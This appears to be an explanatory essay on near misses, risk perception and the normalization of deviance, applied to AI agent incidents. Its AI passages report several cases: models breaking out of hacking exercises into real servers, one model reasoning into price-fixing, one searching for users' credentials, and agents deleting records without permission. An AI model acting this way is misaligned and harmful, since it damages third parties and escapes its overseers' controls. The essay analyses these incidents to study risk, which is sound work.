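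Such scores also show why a count of near misses is a bad measure of risk. Hunter reports that the two most severe of the 74 precursors the NRC identified from 2015 to 2024, one of which was the Duane Arnold storm, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Eliminating all of the other 72 would have reduced the total by only about 35%.

A rough way to include a near miss in the updating rule is to count it as a fraction of a disaster. In the hospital case, an AI agent deleted the appointment records, but they survived because a technician happened to have copied them that morning. If the technician made a copy on one morning in four, the deletion had a 75% chance of ending badly and counts as 0.75 of a disaster. If it was the only incident in 10,000 runs, the first observer's estimate would rise from 1 disaster per 100,000 runs to about 2.1. Recording the deletion as a success because no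 records were lost would instead lower the estimate to 0.83.

AI developers can't yet copy the NRC's method in full, because they have no agreed model of how an AI failure turns into a disaster and few tested failure rates for their safeguards. But unlike nuclear engineers, they can run the event again. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the break-ins to see what else they might have done. In one incident, the model had stopped after realizing that its target was real. In most of the reruns it kept attacking, so the company concluded that its stopping may have been luck. A developer could score an incident by counting how many reruns end in harm.

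Under any method, analysts can only score the paths to disaster that they have thought of. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A strange event may score low only because nobody has imagined how it could get worse.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Near misses are useful, but they do not warn of every kind of disaster. H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, came close to arguing that they do in a book first published in 1931. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this ratio as a triangle and concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

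In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) looked for the data behind Heinrich's ratio and couldn't find them. A co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. Nobody can now check how Heinrich collected his cases or sorted them by severity. Manuele also rejects the rule itself, along with Heinrich's claim that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents. Manuele thinks that claim led companies to retrain workers when they should have fixed the equipment and procedures that made errors likely.

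The National Safety Council's *The Next Level of Workplace Safety* gives figures that seem to contradict the rule. The rate of recordable incidents in American workplaces fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet deaths in 2016 reached an eight-year high of 5,190. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure is a rate and the second is a count, which also depends on how many people are working and in what jobs. Still, an eight-year high would be hard to explain if deaths had fallen in proportion to injuries.

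Individual disasters show how the rule can mislead. In *Major Risk*, Loud recalls the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Many of the workers who died had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent safety record. Investigators later found unworkable procedures and postponed maintenance on critical equipment. The low rate of cuts and falls was almost no guide to the chance of an explosion.

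The best test comes from mining, where American law requires companies to report many events that injure nobody, such as roof falls. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether less serious incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death.

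| Incident in the previous year | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In the first column, every kind of incident predicts deaths and the most severe kind predicts them best, which seems to support Heinrich, at least roughly. But larger mines have more incidents of every kind and more deaths. Most of the effect disappeared once Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, a measure of exposure, and for the other incidents. Disabling injuries remained a moderate predictor of deaths, and events without injury a slight one.

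They found a stronger link when they measured severity by working days lost. After they adjusted for hours worked, a mine that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with a mine that lost none. Mines that lost 16 or fewer days had no higher odds. A later study of mining data, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found that lesser incidents can predict deaths, with significant caveats.

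Changes in reporting complicate all such comparisons. In separate work, Yorio found that reported near misses rise after a fatal event. The mine may have become more dangerous, but its managers may also have started recording near misses they used to ignore.

Small accidents probably predict large ones when they share a cause. A blocked gas alarm is better evidence of explosion risk than a sprained ankle is. Some of the AI incidents do seem to share a cause. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had seen Claude Fable 5 reason its way into price-fixing in a business test, after earlier calling the practice unethical. It had also seen Claude Mythos Preview recklessly search for users' passwords and other credentials. The company now regards the break-ins as more serious cases of the same two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. The minor incidents pointed to these faults, but neither they nor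 the tests before release showed how much damage the faults could do. However, a thousand cases of chatbots getting a date wrong would be very little evidence of whether an agent will attack a stranger's server.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them, so any species that studies its own past will find that it survived, however dangerous its planet is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy their observers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions under which observers exist, not the company.) They conclude that the historical record deserves no confidence as a guide to the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

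An earlier note by Tegmark and Bostrom, which Thomas quotes, applies the idea to an extreme case. Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years. They argue that if intelligent observers need at least that long to evolve, this survival can't rule out that disasters typically sterilize a neighborhood like ours every thousand years. Observers would find themselves in a place that had been spared, no matter how rare such places were.

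Thomas thinks this is a mistake. Survivors' records do look too mild, but the argument leaves out that survival is itself evidence of safety. Suppose that each supervolcanic eruption has a 10% chance of ending all life, and that geologists find ten eruptions in the past 100 generations, none of which did so. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each generation is 10% or 20%.

If the true chance is 20%, planets that survive will show eruptions in only about 18% of generations on average, because the planets with more eruptions are more likely to be dead. The record does understate the danger. But a planet with a 20% chance is also less likely to last 100 generations. It has a 13% chance of doing so, against 37% for a planet where the chance is 10%. The two effects cancel exactly:

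| Evidence | Odds in favor of 10% over 20% |
|---|---|
| Life has lasted 100 generations | 2.8 to 1 |
| Ten eruptions, given that life has lasted | 14 to 1 |
| Both together | 39 to 1 |
| For comparison: ten heads in 100 flips of a coin | 39 to 1 |

The geologists can therefore treat eruptions like coin flips. They should conclude that the true rate is probably close to the one they observe.

The disagreement is about whether our survival is evidence of low risk when nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas argues that it is, using the example of a Martian who studies the Earth and whose own existence never depended on eruptions there. The Martian would treat the Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling has the same facts and, Thomas argues, should reach the same conclusion. The argument is strong, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason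 from one's own existence, and anyone who rejects the step from the Martian to the Earthling can still believe in the anthropic shadow.

Even if Thomas is right, ordinary survivorship bias remains a problem when researchers choose their sample by its outcome. In one of Thomas's examples, a man seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he would have found living centenarians whatever they ate. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have learned a lot. In the same way, a survey of companies that use AI agents will understate the danger if it leaves out those that went out of business because of an agent's mistake.

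For AI catastrophes, the short record is a bigger problem than any anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because no one would survive to record the worst catastrophes. Suppose that systems capable of causing a catastrophe have been in use for three years and none has occurred. If the true rate were one every five years, there would still be a 55% chance of no catastrophe in three years. The systems in use in the third year would also differ from those in the first, so the three years might be weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

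## How vivid failures distort individual judgment

The updating rule for rare incidents requires a count of incidents, the exposure and an honest statement of what the observer knew beforehand. Most people who hear about an AI failure have none of these, so they go by what they can remember, how the danger makes them feel and their own experience. Psychologists have studied the resulting errors since the 1970s. Most of their experiments predate AI agents, so they rely on questions about diseases, small bets and lists of words.

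### Counting by ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. Words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, and people apparently judged how common the words were by how easily they came to mind. In a variant of the test, paying participants for accuracy made no difference.

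Another of their experiments is closer to the way people hear about AI failures. Participants listened to a list of 39 names. One version had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. Some participants then wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Similarly, a person who hears about 19 spectacular AI failures and 20 dull ones may well conclude that most AI failures are spectacular.

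Memory can also mislead people about the causes of an event. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a clinician judging whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician recalls patients who did, notes that nearly all were severely depressed, and concludes that this patient is in danger. But the relevant figure is the share of depressed patients who attempt suicide, which is small, and the clinician has forgotten most of the patients who didn't. People could make the same mistake about Anthropic's four break-ins. All four happened in one outside company's exercises, but that means little without knowing how many of those exercises went well.

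When people can't recall any examples of an event, they may imagine how it could happen, and if a story comes easily, the event seems likely. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) cites a study in which people offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, which would have covered terrorism too. They offered more because the word "terrorism" gave them something to picture.

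### Judging the causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested whether people make such errors about real dangers. They told one group of students that 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from each of 40 other causes. The table pairs causes that killed roughly equal numbers of people. The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of extreme answers.

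| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| Cancer of the digestive system | 95,120 | 4,878 |

The students overestimated the causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the more common ones. They also gave very different estimates for causes with similar tolls. For example, they put homicide at less than half its true figure but still thought it more than three times as common as fatal falls. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that dramatic deaths are easier to remember and that newspaper coverage contributes to this. In a later experiment, they warned people about these biases, but the warning didn't help people correct them.

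The evidence that the news distorts people's sense of risk is weaker than this study's status as a standard example suggests. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared the American data with two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that used largely the same causes of death. In all three countries the media over-reported dramatic deaths. For example, the American newspaper that Lichtenstein and colleagues examined reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. But people overestimated the dramatic causes only in the American data. Together, the three studies favor the view that drama makes no difference to people's estimates over the view that it does, by about seven to one.

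People's estimates did track the deaths they knew of among their own friends, relatives and acquaintances. Pachur suggests that people realize the news is a poor guide to frequency and rely on their own circle instead. The analysis compared only how people ranked the causes, so it could have missed subtler distortions, and it leaves open whether coverage makes people more worried. Still, it is good evidence that people don't simply absorb whatever the headlines emphasize.

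The finding may not carry over to AI agents. Most people know someone who has had a stroke or a car accident, but hardly anyone knows someone whose server was broken into by an AI agent. Without such cases to compare with news coverage, people may have to rely more on the news.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

People who agree on how many deaths a technology causes can still disagree about how risky it is. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarized a decade of research on such disagreements in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In surveys, people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, and two factors explained most of the variation in their ratings. One, which Slovic called dread, is high for hazards that people feel they can't control and that could kill many at once. The other, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood by scientists.

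Dread mattered most in how people judged risk. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths much more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

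People's reactions to a danger also depend on who is responsible for it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe an experiment that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into basements. Even when the risk and the consequences were identical, people felt more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. The difference was almost as large as the effect of multiplying the risk by 4,000.

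An AI agent that escapes from a company's test and attacks strangers would probably score high on both of Slovic's factors, and it has an obvious culprit. We should therefore expect people to react more strongly to it than to a familiar software fault that does as much damage. They may reasonably object more to a risk that someone else imposed on them, or care more about a possible catastrophe than about the same number of deaths spread over many years. But if they also conclude that the event is more likely, they have confused how bad it would be with how often it will happen.

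### Probability neglect

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that people feeling a strong emotion focus on the bad outcome and largely ignore how likely it is. The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others faced a chance of losing $20 instead.

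| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

A person who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock should pay roughly ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. If voters largely ignored probability when thinking about AI disasters, they would support almost the same safety budget whether the chance of a disaster was 1% or 99%. That budget would be far too large in the first case and could easily be too small in the second.

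Later work has weakened the case that emotion is responsible. In a companion experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee had offered 40 people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and got 51% and 47%, a very small difference in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the version with shocks, but *A shocking experiment* (2007) used real shocks and found that people weighed the probabilities much as they do when money is at stake.

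Another explanation doesn't involve emotion. *Valuing Money and Things* points out that a person can multiply $20 by 1% and get 20 cents, but can't do the same with a shock, because a shock isn't a number. On this account, people should be nearly as insensitive to probability when the outcome is dull, as long as it isn't a sum of money.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser tried to isolate the effect of emotion by changing only the description of an outcome. They asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, the average was $241 for a risk of one in 100,000 and $59 for one in a million. When the question added that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful", the averages were $250 and $211. The result fits the theory, but the answers were evidently noisy. One of the groups had only 13 people, and among students who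 read the gruesome description, the median offer was higher for the smaller risk. Even with the plain description, a tenfold difference in risk only quadrupled the average payment.

People handle small probabilities badly even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. In another, people would pay only 20% more for a safety improvement that removed three times as much risk of serious injury. Fear may make this insensitivity worse, but that is much less certain than the insensitivity itself.

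As a result, people tend to sort risks into safe and unsafe. Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people treated a risk below some threshold as zero and paid little or nothing to cover it, but paid far more than the cover was worth once the risk crossed that threshold. In another study, 90% of people who learned that their chance of dying on a car trip was 0.00000025 said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%.

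An individual can often sensibly treat a tiny risk as zero, but a regulator should not make a habit of it. Sunstein notes that a risk of one in 500,000 deserves a good deal of attention if 200 million people face it, because it would kill about 400 of them. Similarly, someone who uses an AI agent a few times a day can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will do something terrible on any given run, but a developer whose agents complete 500 million runs a year should expect 500 such events. A vivid failure may lead the public to reclassify the risk from "safe" to "unsafe" even though its probability has hardly changed.

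### What experience leaves out

In most of these experiments, people read a description of the risk. People who learn about a risk from experience tend to make the opposite error. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) gave 100 students a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the odds, and the other half had to discover them by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and seeing what each one paid.

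In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Most students had pressed only about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. In seven tries, there is a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs one time in ten, so many would have seen no losses from the gamble. They also gave more weight to their later presses than to their earlier ones, which gives a rare event less influence as more presses follow it.

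People who use AI agents are in the same position as the students at the buttons. Suppose that an agent destroys a file in one task out of every 1,000, and that each user has given it 200 tasks. About 82% of users will never have lost a file and will probably think the agent is safer than it is. The other 18% will have seen at least one loss in 200 tasks, which is at least five times the true rate. Most users can therefore be complacent and the rest alarmed, even if they all remember their own experience correctly. Pooling their records would correct both groups' estimates.

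Sales of disaster insurance show both errors in the same population. According to Sunstein, people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then steadily declines. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) measured this pattern for floods across the United States. In communities hit by a large flood, the number of flood policies rose by about 9% and then fell back to its earlier level over roughly nine years. In unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, the number rose about a third as much.

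The updating rule predicts some decline, since quiet years are evidence too. But one more flood should hardly matter to someone who knows the area's long flood history, and few of those who do react should change their minds again within a decade. Gallagher found that the pattern fits people who learn sensibly from floods but forget the older ones or never knew of them. Belief is only part of the explanation, because the government requires many recipients of disaster aid to buy flood insurance. But that requirement can't explain the purchases in the dry communities, where people had only seen the flood on the news.

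If attitudes to AI follow the same course, support for precautions will peak soon after an incident and then fade, whether or not the systems have become safer. AI may differ from floods, though, because developers release new models every few months, while the chance of a flood changes slowly. The old AI failures that people forget therefore sometimes no longer matter.

### Trust in AI after an error

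Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how seeing a computer make mistakes affects people's trust in it. In most of the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, participants predicted from business students' applications how well the students would do. They could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had first seen how the model performed were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than the model's, although the person made larger ones.

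Later research doesn't support the general dislike of computers that the name "algorithm aversion" suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Those participants had usually seen no errors. Dietvorst and colleagues also showed in a follow-up that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People seem to start with fairly high expectations of a computer and judge it harshly when it falls short, particularly if they have no control over it.

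People who see one AI system fail may also think less of other AI systems. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) told participants that either an AI system or an official had made a mistake in a public service, such as a wrong decision about someone's disability benefits. Across 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, those who read about the AI's mistake were more inclined to expect failures from a different AI system than those who read about the official's mistake were to expect them from a different official. Longoni and colleagues argue that this happens because people see AI systems as more alike than human beings are.

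An AI system's failure is evidence about other copies of the same model, since they share its faults, but it is poor evidence about systems that have little in common with it except the label "AI". For example, a chatbot inventing a court case is poor evidence about software that reads X-rays. After an AI failure, it therefore helps to know which model was involved and which other products use it, but news reports don't always mention this.

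Studies that measure attitudes both before and after a real AI failure are scarce, and self-driving cars provide one of the few clear cases. AAA, an association of American motorists, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The share was 73% in April and still 71% a year later. The crash may have reversed a recent gain in confidence instead of creating a new fear, but the surveys can't separate its effect from that of other news, such as a fatal Tesla crash the same month.

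There is even less evidence of this kind about AI agents. Most experiments measure opinion minutes after people read about a failure, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. To find out how much the Hugging Face break-in changed people's beliefs, researchers would need to have questioned the same people before July 2026 and several times afterwards. It would help to ask for a numerical probability as well as a level of worry, since the experiments on dread suggest that people can become more worried without thinking the event is more likely.

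### Small accidents as signals

Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* that an accident matters partly for what it reveals about the technology, so he would object to calling every strong reaction a bias. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people know roughly how trains fail. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause enormous alarm if people take it as a sign that the experts don't understand the system. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but transformed the American nuclear industry.

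A short calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a failure has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 if engineers understand a technology and one in ten if they don't. An observer is 90% sure that they understand it, and then the failure happens. The failure was 100 times as likely if the engineers didn't understand the technology, so the observer's confidence that they do should fall from 90% to about 8%. The observer's estimate of the yearly chance of this failure should rise from 1.1% to 9.2%.

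For an old technology like the railways, the observer might start out 99.99% sure that the engineers understand it. The same failure would lower that confidence only to 99% and raise the estimated chance of another failure from 0.1% to 0.2%. Both calculations depend on how much reason the observer had to trust the engineers and how surprising the failure would be if they were right, not on how much damage it did.

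The signal argument is therefore strongest when a technology has a short record and its developers had believed that the failure was very unlikely. The break-ins of 2026 meet the first condition but only partly meet the second, because Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behavior. In July, anyone who had believed that sandboxes reliably contain AI agents had good reason to change their mind, though people who had closely followed the earlier reports had less to learn.

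The argument is much weaker for a failure of a well-known type, or for the tenth article about the same break-in, which makes the break-in more memorable but adds no evidence. A signal can also weaken once investigators explain it. If they trace an accident to a faulty part that only one machine has, the other machines are about as safe as people had thought. But if the cause is a model that thousands of companies use, the alarm was justified and should spread to those companies.

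Sunstein is less willing than Slovic to defend the public's reactions, and argues that people who consider how bad an outcome is but not how likely it is are thinking less clearly than experts. He makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, when focusing on the worst case may be sensible. The two positions are compatible for much of what people fear, but they conflict over a technology as new as AI agents, because the experts' own probabilities are in doubt and a surprising accident is a reason to doubt them further.

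## Why near misses reassure some people and alarm others

In a near miss, something goes dangerously wrong but nobody gets hurt, so people can take the event as either a warning or a reassurance. Which one they act on depends partly on how someone describes the event to them and partly on what they already knew about the danger.

### Disasters that didn't happen and disasters that almost did

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager who, short of time, had launched an unmanned spacecraft without a peer review or a check of a possible design flaw. In one version of the story, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused trouble soon after launch, but the spacecraft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun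 was in the wrong position and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure, although the manager had made the same decisions each time.

In a second set of studies, participants made a risky choice themselves, such as whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more likely to take the risk, though they did not necessarily think failure was less probable. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish felt risk, which comes from associations and memories, from statistical risk, which people work out by following rules. A near miss seems to lower felt risk and can leave statistical risk unchanged.

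Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who read about earlier lucky escapes were less likely to buy flood insurance or to evacuate before a hurricane. This was also true of people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters.

Describing a near miss differently can make it less reassuring. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient"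 and "vulnerable" near misses, though the labels describe how people interpret an event, and many events allow both interpretations. When a hurricane weakens just before reaching a city, residents can conclude that the city is safe or that it was lucky. When a bomb fails to go off, the public can credit the security services or a faulty detonator.

The reassuring effect of near misses is stronger and better supported than the alarming one. In the hurricane experiments, details of how a storm could have hurt people mostly brought precautions back up to the level of people who had heard of no near miss. Optimism may be part of the reason. In a follow-up experiment, people who read about a harmless near miss became more optimistic in general, but their appetite for risk did not change. Dillon thinks near misses change people's sense of how bad the consequences would be more than their estimate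 of how likely they are.

Most of this research uses imaginary situations, and studies of other settings sometimes find alarm. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, found that a previous near miss made people choose safer responses to a computer security problem when the options were framed as gains. Evidence from real hurricanes is also mixed. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter, cited by Dillon, found that this false alarm played only a minor role in keeping people at home when Hurricane Fran approached later that summer. After Hurricane Andrew narrowly missed Lee County, Florida, in 1992, house prices in its flood zones fell by about 19% relative to other homes in the county, suggesting that the near miss didn't reassure buyers.

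Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, suggests why people might differ, using a theory about how abstractly people think. Someone who thinks concretely gives more weight to the details of a case and less to how often such cases end badly (the base rate). If so, a manager focused on how one test came out fine may be more easily reassured than a colleague who asks how such tests usually end.

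### When it makes sense to feel reassured

Some people who relax after a near miss are reasoning correctly. The chance of a disaster depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how often they end badly. A near miss is evidence that dangerous situations are more common than people thought, but also that they end badly less often. Someone who already knows how common these situations are will learn mostly that they end badly less often, which is a reason to relax, while someone who already knows how often they end badly will learn mostly that they are more common, which is a reason to worry.

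Suppose a manager and an engineer both expect a company's AI agents to delete files without permission 20 times per 100,000 runs, and both expect half of those deletions to be permanent. The manager has seen 20 such deletions in 100,000 runs but is guessing at the share that are permanent, and that guess carries only as much weight as two past deletions. The engineer has studied 100 deletions at other companies but is mostly guessing at how often this company's agents cause them, and that guess carries only as much weight as 1,000 runs with an average of 0.2 deletions. Over the next 10,000 runs, the agents delete files without permission four times, and someone recovers the files each time.

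| Estimate | Manager | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions per 100,000 runs | 20, rising to 22 | 20, rising to 38 |
| Share that are permanent | 50%, falling to 17% | 50%, falling to 48% |
| Permanent losses per 100,000 runs | 10, falling to 3.6 | 10, rising to 18 |

The manager and the engineer have both updated correctly on the same four events, yet they now disagree by a factor of five. In this model, near misses reassure an observer more than a quiet period of the same length only if the observer's opinion about how often dangerous situations arise is based on more cases than their opinion about how those situations end. The manager's opinion about frequency is based on 20 cases and their opinion about outcomes on two, while the engineer's are based on a fifth of a case and 100 cases, respectively.

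Safety specialists are often in the engineer's position and their audience in the manager's, so a warning about near misses can easily backfire. Workers who hear that a tank has nearly exploded dozens of times may sensibly wonder how close it really came. To persuade them, the specialist has to show how often such events end in an explosion.

The manager's conclusion also depends on not knowing why the files survived. If a technician happened to copy them each time, the four recoveries are evidence about the technician's habits and very little evidence that deletions are harmless. This defense also doesn't cover people who take more risks without lowering their estimate of the probability, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants seem to have done.

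### Judging a decision by how it turned out

The ratings of the lucky project manager are an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. The standard demonstration is *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), by Baron and Hershey, in which students read about medical and financial decisions. In one case, a surgeon operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients died from the operation. Some students read that the man survived and others that he died. They all knew what the surgeon had known, so the result should not have affected their view of the decision, but they judged it more favorably when the patient lived. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't influence their judgments, but they then judged decisions more favorably when the outcome was good.

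An organization that judges people by outcomes will tend to reward risk-taking. If skipping a review causes one mission in ten to fail, nine in ten of the managers who skip it will finish sooner and look more efficient than their careful colleagues. The tenth will take the blame for a choice all ten made. Outcome bias also makes reasonable decisions look negligent after a disaster, so the same organization may punish someone who took a sensible risk and lost.

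Hindsight makes near misses hard to judge, even for experts. Tinsley observes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, which is a good reason to study them. But investigators search closely for warnings after a disaster and rarely catalogue the similar events that led to nothing, so they can't easily tell how strong the warnings were.

### How a warning becomes routine

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organization can get used to near misses. It examines the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from their own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

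Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and under the original design hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found gas damage to a ring. They investigated, concluded that they understood the problem and judged the risk acceptable, partly because each joint had a second ring as a backup. More damage followed on later flights. As long as it looked like damage they had already accepted, they had no obvious reason to stop flying, and each safe landing widened the range of damage that seemed normal. Vaughan stresses that these people mostly followed the rules and, as they understood the situation, were not gambling with the crew's lives.

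The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to how NASA had interpreted the damage. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only when the damage was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was wrong, and officials were treating evidence of a failing design as a safety margin.

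The night before *Challenger* launched, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the rings. They and their managers mainly discussed earlier flights with ring damage, which had happened at both high and low temperatures, so the pattern was unclear. The commission later added the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and *Challenger*'s joint was at around freezing when it launched.

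NASA repeated the mistake with *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights that landed safely. According to Design World, the accident board named NASA's safety climate as a main reason the agency hadn't recognized those flights as near misses.

The habit is common outside space flight. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes how even egregious violations of medical standards can become normal and persist for years. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives the example of a Southwest Airlines flight that ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, in 2000. The pilots had made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach that had worked before.

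The same page summarizes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines learned from near misses, but only from types that people already knew could cause accidents. That is encouraging for familiar dangers but discouraging for new types of failure, which have not yet caused any accidents.

Even good data on near misses can be ambiguous. Researchers counted how often in one month two aircraft on the ground at an airport came within three seconds of a possible collision, but there were no collisions.

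| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

Georgetown University states that near collisions were 31% more common at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by these figures the rate at Atlanta was about 11% lower. Memphis had the fewest close calls but by far the highest rate. The counts don't show whether its controllers were running unusual risks or were unusually good at handling aircraft that are close together.

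### Two accounts of Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic's 2026 break-ins were both incidents and near misses for something worse. The company has published two quite different accounts of why they happened.

In July, Anthropic judged the three break-ins it then knew of to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault was in the test setup rather than the models' inclinations. The models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It also noted that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks, and that its newest model had stopped when it realized its target was real. These points gave the company "cautious optimism".

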